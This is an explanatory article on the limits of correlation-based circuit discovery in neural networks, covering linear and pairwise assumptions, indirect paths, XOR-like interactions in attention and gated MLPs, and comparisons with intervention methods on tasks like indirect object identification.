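# Limitations of correlation-based circuit discovery: linear approximation, indirect causal paths and static data

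## Circuits in neural networks and how correlations are used to find them

Circuit discovery is a branch of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside artificial neural networks. It aims to find the part of a network, called a circuit, that produces a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The most dependable methods change the network's internal activity piece by piece and measure the effect on the output, which takes a lot of computation. Correlation-based circuit discovery takes less computation. It records the network's activity on a set of inputs, without altering it, and links the parts whose activity rises and falls together. The approach comes from neuroscience and shares an old difficulty with it, which is that two things can be active together although neither affects the other.

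### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts, at every position, which token comes next. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Much circuit research still relies on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers.

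Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then copies over a weighted mix of their information. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer, 144 in all. The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original size. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons, and GPT-2 small has 3,072 of them in each layer.

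Heads and MLPs do not simply hand their results to the next layer. They add them to a running total, the residual stream, which every later layer takes as its input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the total after layer L as

h(L) = h(0) + [Attn(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [Attn(L) + MLP(L)]

where h(0) is the original token vector and each bracket holds what one layer added. The sum explains why circuits in transformers are hard to trace. A head in layer 2 can affect a head in layer 9 directly, because its contribution is still in the total seven layers later. It can also affect that head indirectly, if an MLP in layer 5 picks up the contribution and writes something new in response. Among the heads of GPT-2 small alone, 9,504 pairs sit in different layers, and every one of them is a possible direct connection.

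### Circuits, features and interventions

To define circuits, researchers represent the network as a graph. The nodes are its components, and the edges are the connections through which one component can influence a later one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subset of those nodes and edges, where each edge stands for a direct causal pathway. A component that is active during a task therefore belongs in the circuit only if it helps to produce the behaviour.

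Researchers choose what to treat as a circuit's components. Attention heads are convenient because there are few of them. Neurons are smaller units, but many respond to several unrelated things, so researchers may learn little from knowing that one is active. Much recent work therefore uses features, which are directions in the network's activity that each tend to respond to one recognisable concept. Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. These entries are the features, and nearly all of them are zero on any given token.

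Much of the evidence on circuits comes from one small task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Elon and Sam finished their meeting, Elon gave the model to", and the right continuation is "Sam". Researchers score the network by its logit difference, which is the raw score it gives the right name minus the score it gives the wrong one. GPT-2 small averages 3.55, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability by hand to 26 attention heads. Some of the heads detect that a name occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls this work the standard for manual tracing.

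Wang's team found those heads by intervening in the network. The crudest intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average, or to the value it takes on some other input. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that the simpler ablations can push a network into states that ordinary text would never produce. Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the network on one prompt and stores all its activity, runs it again on an altered prompt, and then copies a single component's activity from one run into the other. If putting back one head's original activity restores the answer "Sam", that head carries information the task needs. Path patching, the variant Wang's team used, confines the swap to chosen routes through the network.

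A finished circuit then faces a test of faithfulness: how closely does it reproduce the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated? A common formula is

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full network's score − score with everything ablated)

For IOI, replacing every head's activity with its activity on a prompt with the names swapped changes the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.55. The 26-head circuit on its own gives a logit difference of 4.11, so its faithfulness is (4.11 + 3.55) / (3.55 + 3.55), or 1.08. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole network does, so it does not exactly reproduce the network's behaviour.

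### The correlational recipe

Patching 144 heads is easy enough. Neurons are another matter. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons in the small open models it examines, and even the lower figure gives some 26 billion pairs. Nobody is going to intervene on each of those. Correlation offers a way round the problem, and the procedure is short:

1. Choose a set of inputs on which the network shows the behaviour (the discovery dataset) and run each one through the network.
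2. Record the activity of every component, so that each ends up with one long column of numbers.
3. Score every pair of columns with a measure of association, a number for how strongly the two go together.
4. Point each link from the component in the earlier layer to the one in the later layer.
5. Drop the links that score below a threshold and read what remains as the circuit.

The arrows in the finished graph get their direction in step 4 from the network's architecture, since information in a single pass cannot flow back to an earlier layer. The recorded numbers cannot determine the direction because the association between A and B is the same as the association between B and A.

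The most familiar measure for step 3 is the Pearson correlation, r, which is the covariance of two components divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and at either extreme the two components have an exact linear relationship.

SAE features are inactive on most tokens, so researchers often record only whether each feature is active. The co-occurrence count of two features is the number of tokens on which both are active. Jaccard similarity, which *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) lists among several such scores for SAE features, divides that count by the number of tokens on which at least one is active. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two features are active together with how often they would be if they were independent. Mutual information averages the same comparison over all four combinations of active and inactive.

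Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tokens. Two common features, A and B, are active on 100 and 80 tokens, and they are active together on 60. Two rare features, C and D, are active on two tokens each, and they are active together on one.

| Measure | Formula | A and B | C and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence count | n(both) | 60 | 1 |
| Jaccard similarity | n(both) / n(either) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Pearson correlation, on 0/1 values | covariance / (sd × sd) | 0.64 | 0.50 |
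| PMI | log₂ [P(both) / (P(one) × P(other))] | 2.9 | 8.0 |

The common pair ranks far higher by count, but the rare pair ranks far higher by PMI because of a single shared token. Switching measures can therefore produce a different circuit from the same recordings. Two papers use partial remedies. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), which applies PMI to networks trained on gene activity, pools about four million positions and keeps only links that shuffled data would produce less than once in a thousand times. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a normalised form of PMI.

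A high score can also be interpreted in more than one way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) treats two features with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 as possibly redundant, meaning that the autoencoder may have learned nearly the same feature twice. The circuit discovery method would use the same evidence to draw a link between features in different layers.

### An early method: counting codes in attention heads

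One of the simplest versions of the method comes from O'Neill and Bui (2024). In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, they reasoned that an attention head in a circuit should behave recognisably differently when the circuit is active. For each task, they wrote 250 positive examples, which GPT-2 small can complete correctly, and 250 negative examples, which are close copies with no right answer. In the negative version of the IOI prompt above, a third person, Andrej, gives the model away, so nothing favours Elon over Sam.

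They recorded the output of each of the 144 heads, averaged over the tokens of each prompt, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 200 features on just ten of the examples. For each head on each prompt, they kept only the index of the most active feature, which they call a code, so each prompt became a list of 144 integers.

The "node-level" form of the method calculates, for each head, the share of its codes that appear only in positive examples. The "edge-level" form scores pairs of heads. For example, if head X has code 17 and head Y has code 40 together in four positive examples and no negative ones, that combination adds four to the pair's score. If it also appeared in even one negative example, it would add nothing. The method then ranks all 10,296 pairs of heads, keeps the top half, counts how often each head appears in it, and puts the heads with the highest counts into the circuit.

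Despite its name, the edge-level method produces a list of heads. The arrows in O'Neill and Bui's circuit diagrams run by default from every chosen head in one layer to every chosen head in the next, so they are not evidence that one particular head influences another.

O'Neill and Bui's method ranked heads well when they tested it against published circuits for three tasks: IOI, "greater-than" (ending a phrase such as "The war lasted from 1807 to 18" with a later year) and docstring completion (predicting the next argument name in a Python function's documentation). They compared it mainly with ACDC, an algorithm that ablates connections one by one and keeps those whose removal hurts performance. Their method matched the published circuits better than ACDC and two older pruning techniques in every comparison except the edge-level docstring test, where ACDC did better. It finished in under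 three seconds on GPT-2 small, where ACDC takes hours. It also identified two "negative name movers", heads that make the correct name less likely, which ACDC tends to miss.

The method's circuits were larger than the published ones. For IOI, it chose 40 heads, compared with 26 in Wang's circuit, so at least 14 of the 40 are outside the published circuit. With every other head corrupted, the 40 heads gave a logit difference of 3.62, slightly above the full network's 3.55, while 40 heads drawn at random from the rest gave −2.23. This is good evidence that the important heads are among the 40, but much weaker evidence that all 40 matter, because including a head that contributes nothing does not reduce faithfulness. For greater-than, the method kept 29 heads, compared with nine in the published circuit. Several of the extra heads are in the last two layers, where earlier work attributed the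 computation to MLPs, and O'Neill and Bui wonder whether those heads do any useful computation for the task. They recorded only the heads, so the method could not have found an MLP that did this computation.

Two choices also required prior knowledge. For the circuits they tested this way, O'Neill and Bui used the threshold that best matched the published circuit. This can't be done for an unknown circuit, though the best threshold was about the same for IOI and greater-than. They also needed negative examples that switched the circuit off. When they tried greater-than negatives whose start year ended in "01", performance fell, probably because GPT-2 small was still comparing years.

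### Connectomes, modules and networks

Other researchers have kept the method but changed the components, the measure or how they use the graph. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with 16,384 features per layer. For each prompt, such as one about the capital of China, they took the five most active features at each token and linked pairs in adjacent layers whose Pearson correlation across the prompt's tokens exceeded 0.9. They then removed features that activate on more than 1% of tokens in general text and treated each remaining connected cluster as a module.

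A threshold of 0.9 is less strict than it sounds for features this sparse. If two features are each active on only one token of the prompt, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1, regardless of why each responded to it. Deng and colleagues therefore had only candidate modules from the correlations, and they ablated each one to see which mattered. Typically only two or three per prompt had a marked effect on the output. Those few could be used to change the model's answers. For example, suppressing the China module while amplifying a Nigeria module made the model answer questions about China with facts about Nigeria. Swaps of this kind between countries succeeded 96% of the time on average. For verbs (synonyms, past tenses and so on), the figure was 48%.

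Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2025), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, stayed closer to brain research. They computed the absolute Pearson correlation between every pair of hidden neurons and called the resulting table a functional connectome. Nearly every pair has some correlation, so the table describes a graph in which almost all neurons are connected to each other. Researchers usually keep only the correlations above a threshold, but Songdechakraiwut and Wu object that changing the threshold can substantially change the graph and the study's outcome. They instead analysed the graph's shape across all thresholds at once. Wu, He and Songdechakraiwut (2025), in *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes*, recomputed such a table after every round of training and stopped training when it stabilised. Neither use requires any single link to be causal, and a correlation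 table can summarise a network's state well even if it is a poor guide to which neurons influence which.

Some methods do not score pairs. In *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) borrowed independent component analysis from brain imaging. This method splits recorded activity into a handful of patterns that are as independent as possible, each of which picks out a group of neurons that are active together. The researchers also tested the groups by intervening, and found that switching off certain groups, typically under 2% of the neurons, badly damaged the models' performance. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) uses regression to learn the links between SAE features in GPT-2 small, where feature numbers within a single layer exceed 20,000.

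### Where the idea comes from

Neuroscientists asked what a correlation between two neurons means long before transformers existed. They have no wiring diagram of a living brain and can stimulate or silence only a few cells at a time, so they often infer connections from recorded activity. Magrans de Abril, Yoshimoto and Doya (2017), in *Connectivity Inference from Neural Recording Data*, distinguish three meanings of "connected". Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between recorded activities. Effective connectivity is the direct influence of one neuron on another. Anatomical connectivity is the existence of a physical synapse.

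Two neurons that receive input from the same third neuron will show functional connectivity even if no synapse joins them. A real synapse may also go undetected if the first neuron is inactive during the recording. Magrans de Abril and colleagues write that Pearson correlation requires the least computation of the available measures, but that it gives no causal direction and cannot distinguish direct links from indirect ones.

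Unlike neuroscientists, researchers who study artificial networks know every connection, since the weights are stored in a file, and they can alter any component and run the same input again. The practical reason they still borrow correlation-based methods from neuroscience is that these methods take less computation than altering components one by one.

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) gives a sense of how much computation interventions require. The study ablated SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and measured how all the features in later layers responded. Doing this for 120 features on 200 cells took 24,776 forward passes and seven and a half hours. At the same rate, ablating every feature outside the last layer would take almost 16 million passes. Recording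 activity to compute correlations takes one pass per cell, or 200 in all, and the same recordings can be used for every pair of features.

Kendiukhov also compared the ablation results with a PMI graph of the same model and found that 91 to 95% of the features affected by ablation were also linked in the PMI graph. Kendiukhov takes this agreement as validation of both methods, but it seems to be weak evidence. Between layers 0 and 5, for instance, the PMI graph had links to 4,101 of the 4,608 features in the later layer, or 89%, so a random selection of features would have shown nearly the same overlap as the observed 90.6%. The two analyses also started from entirely different source features, so they never tested the same link.

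### What the recipe takes for granted

Anyone who reads a thresholded correlation graph as a circuit makes three assumptions, one of which is that dependence between components is roughly linear and pairwise. Songdechakraiwut and Wu acknowledge that Pearson correlation captures linear relationships, and say they chose it because it is common in brain research, easy to interpret and fast. Counting co-occurrences doesn't assume linearity, but it discards how strongly each feature responds and still compares components two at a time. Transformers contain many nonlinear steps, and a neuron typically combines many inputs at once.

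The method also assumes that direct edges are enough to describe a circuit. Deng and colleagues, for example, drew edges only between adjacent layers, although the residual stream lets a layer write to any later one. A high score also doesn't show that an edge is direct. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) points out that covariance between SAE features combines direct dependence with dependence caused by a third feature or by something as general as the topic of the text.

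Finally, the discovery dataset has to be representative. Deng and colleagues built each graph from one prompt, and O'Neill and Bui trained their autoencoder on ten. More examples help only if the network handles them all in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* criticizes methods that average intervention scores over a dataset because they treat every example as the same computation and return one circuit without testing whether there is only one. The same criticism applies to correlations pooled over a dataset.

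## What correlation between two components can and cannot detect

The assumption that components depend on one another in a linear, pairwise way combines two assumptions. The first is that a straight line fairly describes how two components vary together. The second is that dependence can be found by examining components two at a time, which can fail because a component may respond to a combination of inputs but to none of them singly. Discussions of correlation often conflate the two assumptions, but they have different remedies, and for features that are simply on or off, the restriction to pairs causes the problem.

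### What r measures

For n recordings of two components X and Y, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two averages. The top of the fraction is large when the components tend to be above their averages on the same tokens. The bottom removes the effect of scale, so doubling one component's activity leaves r unchanged.

Geometrically, r is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one for each component. Each arrow represents the component's column of numbers, with the column's average subtracted, in a space with one axis per recording. The value of r is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Deng and colleagues used a threshold of 0.9, which keeps only pairs whose arrows lie within about 26 degrees of each other.

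Now try to predict Y from X with a straight line. The line with the smallest average squared error has slope cov(X, Y) / var(X), and the errors it leaves have variance

var(Y) × (1 − r²)

so r² is the share of Y's variance that the best straight line explains. An r of 0.9 corresponds to 81% of the variance, but an r of 0.5 to only 25%. When r is 0, the best line is flat and predicts Y's average whatever X does. A curve might still predict Y perfectly.

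### Curved relationships

If a component x is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, and ReLU turns its negative values into zero, the covariance of x and ReLU(x) is 1/6 and their variances are 1/3 and 5/48. Their correlation is therefore r = (1/6) / √(1/3 × 5/48), or about 0.89. The best-fitting line explains 80% of the variance in ReLU(x), even though half of the curve is flat.

If x is distributed symmetrically around 0, the correlation r between x and |x| is 0, even though x completely determines |x|. This is because the contributions of x and −x to the covariance cancel.

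ReLU is also a favorable example for correlation because it bends in the middle of the input range. Many neurons respond only to unusually high inputs. If the output stays at zero until x passes 0.8, it is nonzero 10% of the time and r falls to 0.46.

| Output | Active | r | r² | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) | 50% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| ReLU(x − 0.8) | 10% | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
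| \|x\| | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows the simplest remedy, Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each value with its position in the sorted list before calculating r. It gives 1 for any relationship that always rises, even if it is curved. It helps less when most of the outputs tie at zero, and it doesn't help with |x|, which falls before it rises.

Rank correlation can do worse than Pearson correlation on components that are rarely active. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring how well a unit's activity matches a label for some concept. One test used units whose correct label was known and checked whether each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation averaged 0.877, the best result, and Spearman 0.085, the worst. Another test randomly deleted half of the correct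 labels, which should lower the score. Pearson correlation fell in 99% of cases and Spearman in 64%. Spearman does badly because the unit is quiet and the concept absent on most inputs, and the ordering of those inputs, which is mostly noise, dominates the ranks.

Distance correlation compares how far apart every two recordings are in X with how far apart they are in Y. *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2007), which introduced the measure, proves that it is zero only if the variables are independent. For x and |x|, it is exactly 0.5. In the simulations of *Brownian distance covariance* (2010), tests that use it were more reliable than rank-based tests at detecting relationships that both rise and fall. The direct method needs a distance between every two recordings, or about 50 trillion distances per component for ten million tokens. Faster algorithms exist,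 but they all require more computation than r.

Mutual information is also zero only under independence, but when activity is continuous, the result depends on how the researcher sorts it into bins. With four equal bins for x and two for |x|, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum possible, because the bin of x determines the bin of |x|. With only two bins for x, negative and positive, it is 0, because the sign of x gives no information about its size. Researchers who record only whether a component is active also reduce its activity to two bins before they calculate anything.

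Correlation can miss nonlinear relationships between components. Nonlinear methods can address this, and the problem may be modest in practice. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* reports that a nonlinear version of its regression finds similar graphs but requires more computation.

### One input at a time

Suppose that A and B are independent inputs, each on half of the time. If an output is on only when both are on (AND), it has an r of 0.58 with each input. If it is on when exactly one of them is on (XOR, or "exclusive or"), r is 0 with each input. When A is on, the XOR output is on whenever B is off, and when A is off, it is on whenever B is on. Either way the output is on half of the time, so knowing A alone does not help predict it.

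Unlike |x|, which depends on x, the XOR output is independent of A, so its distance correlation and mutual information with A are zero as well. Any measure that uses only A and the output will also miss the relationship, even if it can detect nonlinear ones, because the relationship involves both inputs and the output together.

Addition on a clock face also shows this. Let a and b be hours between 0 and 11, chosen independently and uniformly, and let c be the remainder when a + b is divided by 12. Whatever a is, c is equally likely to be any hour. Together a and b determine c, which carries 3.6 bits of information, but neither gives any information about c on its own. The same holds for addition modulo any number, including XOR, which is addition modulo 2. However a network encodes the numbers, a component whose activity depends only on a is independent of any component whose activity depends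 only on c.

Both limits can appear within one calculation. Suppose the network turns each hour into an angle, u for a and v for b, and uses the identity

cos(u + v) = cos u × cos v − sin u × sin v

A component holding cos u has a Pearson correlation of 0 with a component holding the product cos u × cos v. The two aren't independent, since the product must be zero whenever cos u is, so distance correlation or mutual information would detect this link. The product has a Pearson correlation of 0.71 with the final answer, cos(u + v). A graph of Pearson correlations would therefore include the second step of the calculation but leave out the first. No pairwise measure would connect cos u directly with the answer.

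For two on/off components, zero Pearson correlation (r) implies independence. The components have four joint states: both on, both off, and either one on alone. Once the researcher knows how often each component is on, the share of tokens on which both are on determines the other three shares. The covariance is the both-on share minus the share expected under independence, so if it is zero, all four states occur exactly as often as independence implies. Switching from Pearson correlation to PMI or mutual information can therefore reorder the links between on/off components, but it can't reveal a dependence where r is zero.

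Fontana (2016), in *An Artificial Neural Network to Find Correlation Patterns*, gives an example with more inputs, in which a seventh on/off variable is on only if the other six are all on. Fontana thinks a pairwise analysis is very unlikely to capture this rule, but whether it does depends on the threshold. If the six inputs are fair and independent, each has a correlation of r = 0.13 with the seventh variable. That is easy to distinguish from zero with 10,000 recordings, but far below a cut-off of 0.9.

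A weak correlation with each input doesn't necessarily mean that the information is lost. In *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, Lynn (2025) asked how much of a neuron's activity follows from its dependence on single inputs. For each neuron, Lynn built the most random model that still matches its average activity and its correlation with every chosen input. This model is mathematically an artificial neuron, which passes a weighted sum of its inputs through an S-shaped curve. It explains nothing of XOR, but it reproduces AND and OR perfectly, even though r is only 0.58 with each input, because both rules require only a threshold on the sum of the two inputs.

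Real neurons behaved more like AND than XOR. In recordings from a mouse's hippocampus, models with a median of 214 inputs explained over 90% of the variability and correctly predicted 99.85% of the correlations among three neurons. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, models with a median of five inputs explained 62% of the variability.

Lynn's result is the best evidence that examining inputs one at a time might be enough, but it concerns prediction more than mechanism. Lynn chose as inputs the recorded neurons that best predicted the output at the same moment, and acknowledges that the weights may reflect causes outside the recording. If one neuron computes an XOR and ten others copy the result, single-input dependencies will explain the ten copies very well but won't explain the XOR at all. A correlation graph of a transformer has the same weakness, because a result is much easier to trace once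 the network has computed it.

### Where transformers multiply

Correlation is fairly reliable for detecting how an ordinary ReLU neuron depends on its inputs. The neuron applies a non-decreasing function to a weighted sum, so if its inputs are independent, its correlation with each input has the same sign as that input's weight. A single ReLU neuron can't compute XOR. But transformers also multiply some signals together, and a product can behave just like XOR.

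Attention is the main one. To decide how much one token should draw on an earlier token, a head turns the first token's vector into a "query" and the earlier token's vector into a "key", multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) rewrites this attention score in terms of SAE features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + bias terms

Here zᵢ is the activity of feature i at the query's position, zⱼ is the activity of feature j at the key's position, and sᵢⱼ is a fixed number that depends only on the network's weights. If either feature is inactive, the pair adds nothing to the double sum. Some of the bias terms depend on only one feature, but the double sum is what lets a head match one token against another.

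*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small task that isolates this matching. A single attention head receives 16 items, each with a label and two hidden strings of +1s and −1s chosen at random. It also receives a selector that encodes the same strings as one of the items in a different way, and it must find that item and report its label. At each position in a string, an item matches the selector if the product of their two values is +1. This product is XOR with +1 and −1 in place of 0 and 1, and for an item chosen at random it is independent of either value alone.

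Lee and colleagues nevertheless recovered the matching with a kind of covariance. They averaged the products of query and key entries over pairs that matched on one hidden string, then subtracted the same average for pairs that didn't, keeping the other string the same in both conditions. The difference identifies the directions the head uses for that string. When they swapped two items' coordinates along the directions for both strings, all of the head's attention moved from one item to the other. Swapping coordinates along random directions had a much smaller effect.

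Splitting the data can reveal a correlation that cancels out over the full set. For two inputs A and B, r is 0 over all inputs, but it is 1 among inputs where their XOR is off and −1 where it is on. However, someone has to know where to split. Lee and colleagues point out that their method depends on a human definition of the feature, and its results also became less clean when the head had too few dimensions to keep the two strings apart. They also found such matching directions in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, including directions for the category of an item in a list.

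This kind of cancellation may also occur in GPT-2 small's circuit for completing a sentence with the right name. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) breaks down the attention score from the end of a prompt to the second name in it, and finds that a few feature pairs explain almost all of the score. These pairs raise the score when the second name is the right answer, as "Sam" is in the Elon and Sam prompt, and lower it when the names come in the other order and the second name is the wrong answer. Pooling equal numbers of both kinds of prompt would average an increase with a decrease.

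MLPs can also multiply. Many recent models, including the Llama and Gemma families, use gated MLPs, which compute two weighted sums of the input, pass one through a nonlinear function and multiply it by the other. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) studies a simplified version without the nonlinear function, in which every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. In a six-layer model trained on children's stories, it finds a feature for phrases like "not good" that works much like an AND gate. Features for negation and negative sentiment interact strongly, but neither kind has much effect by itself.

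### What changes when features are rare

The correlation of XOR with each input is zero only when both inputs are on half of the time, and SAE features are on much less often than that. If each input is on for 1% of tokens, the correlation is 0.70.

| Each input on | r with AND | r with OR | r with XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tokens | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
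| 1% | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The correlation between A and the XOR output depends heavily on how often B is on. The output matches A when B is off and is the opposite of A when B is on. If B is on half of the time, the two cases cancel out. If B is on 1% of the time, the output nearly always matches A, and the link between them is obvious. If B is on 90% of the time, the correlation is negative.

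Sparsity makes XOR easier to detect with correlation but makes AND harder. When inputs A and B are rare, AND's correlation with each of them is roughly the square root of how often the other one is on, which is 0.10 at a rate of 1%. The correlation is low because B is usually off when A is on, so AND stays off too. A feature for "not good" could therefore depend entirely on two earlier features and still have a low correlation with both. This seems a more serious problem for SAE features than XOR, because combining two specific concepts into a more specific one is an obvious thing for a language model to do. The calculation assumes that the inputs are independent. Related concepts tend to appear together in text, which would usually raise the correlation.

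In the last row, OR and XOR have almost the same correlation with their inputs because they differ only when both inputs are on, which happens on one token in 10,000. A researcher could find the link without knowing which rule the network applies. If each input were on for 0.1% of tokens, a recording of ten million tokens would contain about ten on which the rules differ.

### Measuring joint effects, and the cost

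Several measures do take in three or more components. One of the simplest asks how much information two inputs give together beyond what they give separately:

I(A, B; Y) − I(A; Y) − I(B; Y)

where I is mutual information and Y is the output. With fair, independent inputs, XOR scores 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, so all of the information is joint. AND scores 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.19 bits. Researchers can also add the product A × B to a regression and check whether the prediction improves.

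Fontana proposes a measure for any number of variables. It compares how often a rule holds in the real data with how often it holds in scrambled data, where each variable keeps its own values but loses its connection with the others. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the scrambled rate to the real rate. If Y is the XOR of A and B, that rule holds in all of the real data and half of the scrambled data, so it scores 0.5. The difficulty is finding the rule. Fontana used an evolutionary algorithm to search for rules of the form "at least so many of these genes have mutated" in data on 1,000 genes from 100 cancer patients. Rules of this form include AND and OR but not XOR, and with so many possible rules and so few patients, some high scores are bound to be due to chance.

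The main obstacle for circuit discovery is the number of combinations. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) scored every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small and found some that resemble AND and OR gates. With 24,576 features per layer, that meant more than six billion pairs. Testing every two features in one layer against every feature in the next would have required about 82 trillion combinations, over 12,000 times as many.

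More computing power alone wouldn't solve the problem, because there is also too little data. Balcells and colleagues found that 86% of feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer in ten million tokens. For most pairs, then, there are at most ten examples, and often none, of what a third feature does when both are active.

Testing larger groups is impractical without some way of narrowing the search. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, looks for cases in which suppressing several neurons together changes another neuron. Testing every group against every other takes a number of tests that grows as 3^N for N neurons. Bleher builds up from smaller groups instead, which reduces the growth to N^(k+1), where k is the largest order of interaction considered. The demonstration networks have seven or eight hidden neurons. The results are also hard to interpret,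 because a joint effect between neurons can be real without being something the network learned to do. Trained networks had far more joint relations than networks that Bleher wired by hand for the same task, but so did networks with random weights.

A more promising shortcut is to use the weights. In the attention formula above, sᵢⱼ is computed directly from the network's parameters, so a researcher can list the feature pairs with the greatest potential to interact before recording any activations. The same is true of bilinear MLPs. This largely removes the need to guess which combinations to test, at least within one layer. The researcher then needs recordings only to check which of the listed pairs are ever active together.

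### The reply that features combine linearly

Some researchers think SAE features avoid most of these difficulties. In *CorrSteer*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) argue that Pearson correlation suits SAE features because the autoencoder adds them together linearly to rebuild a layer's activity. They cite tests by Oikarinen and colleagues, which favoured Pearson correlation for matching single units with labels. Those results are a good reason to prefer Pearson correlation to rank correlation for rarely active units, but they don't show whether one feature depends linearly on another.

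The argument from addition has a similar gap, because an autoencoder's sum describes only how features make up the activity of one layer. A circuit describes how features in one layer produce features in a later one, through attention, the MLP and the later autoencoder's own nonlinear step. Even if features add up perfectly within every layer, the network can still multiply them between layers.

Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, dispute even the claim about a single layer. Their example is "Starbucks", whose meaning is more than "star" plus "coffee". They trained autoencoders that rebuild a layer's activity from features and from products of two or three features. These reconstructed the activity about as well as ordinary autoencoders, sometimes slightly worse, so the products weren't necessary for accuracy. But the average score rose by about 8% in tests that used a single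 feature to identify things like a text's topic or language.

In GPT-2 small, the strength of the learned interaction between two features had a correlation of only 0.06 with how often both were active on the same token. The ordinary covariance of SAE features had a correlation of 0.82 with the same measure. If the learned interactions are genuine, counting co-occurrences is nearly useless for finding them.

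The 0.06 is itself a Pearson correlation, and the counts probably vary enormously from pair to pair, so it could miss a curved relationship. The interaction strength also describes how an autoencoder rebuilds one layer, not how one layer influences another. Koromilas and colleagues did intervene on GPT-2 by adding pairs of feature directions to its activity, and the intended combined concept became more likely in 71% of cases. But they added the two directions as a plain sum, so the experiment supports the new features more than it supports the products.

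CorrSteer is a practical test of whether linear correlation is good enough. It tries to improve a model's answers by steering, which means adding chosen feature directions to the model's activations as it writes. Cho and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B answer up to 4,000 questions per benchmark and recorded its SAE features on the tokens it generated. They correlated each feature with whether the answer was correct, took the most positively correlated feature in each layer, and added each one at its average strength on correct answers. A second version keeps only the features that improve results when used for steering.

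They compared both with selection by mutual information. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. BBQ tests for social bias, and its text gives enough information to answer the disambiguated questions but not the ambiguous ones. The figures are the percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Benchmark | No steering | Pearson | Pearson, then pruned | Mutual information |
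|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 52.21 | 55.48 ± 0.59 | 54.70 ± 1.22 | 54.97 ± 0.87 |
| BBQ, ambiguous | 59.46 | 62.06 ± 0.84 | 66.00 ± 2.15 | 64.81 ± 2.12 |
| BBQ, disambiguated | 75.38 | 76.53 ± 0.23 | 76.48 ± 0.64 | 76.25 ± 0.59 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that correlation outperforms mutual information and attribute this to the linear design of SAEs, but their results support little more than a tie. The gap on MMLU is half a percentage point, smaller than either method's standard deviation. On ambiguous BBQ questions, mutual information beats plain Pearson selection, and Pearson does better only after the extra pruning, which wasn't applied to the mutual information method.

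Pearson correlation and mutual information detect exactly the same dependencies between two binary variables. An answer is either right or wrong, and a sparse feature is, to a first approximation, either active or not, so we would expect the comparison to end in a draw. This result could have occurred however nonlinear the network is.

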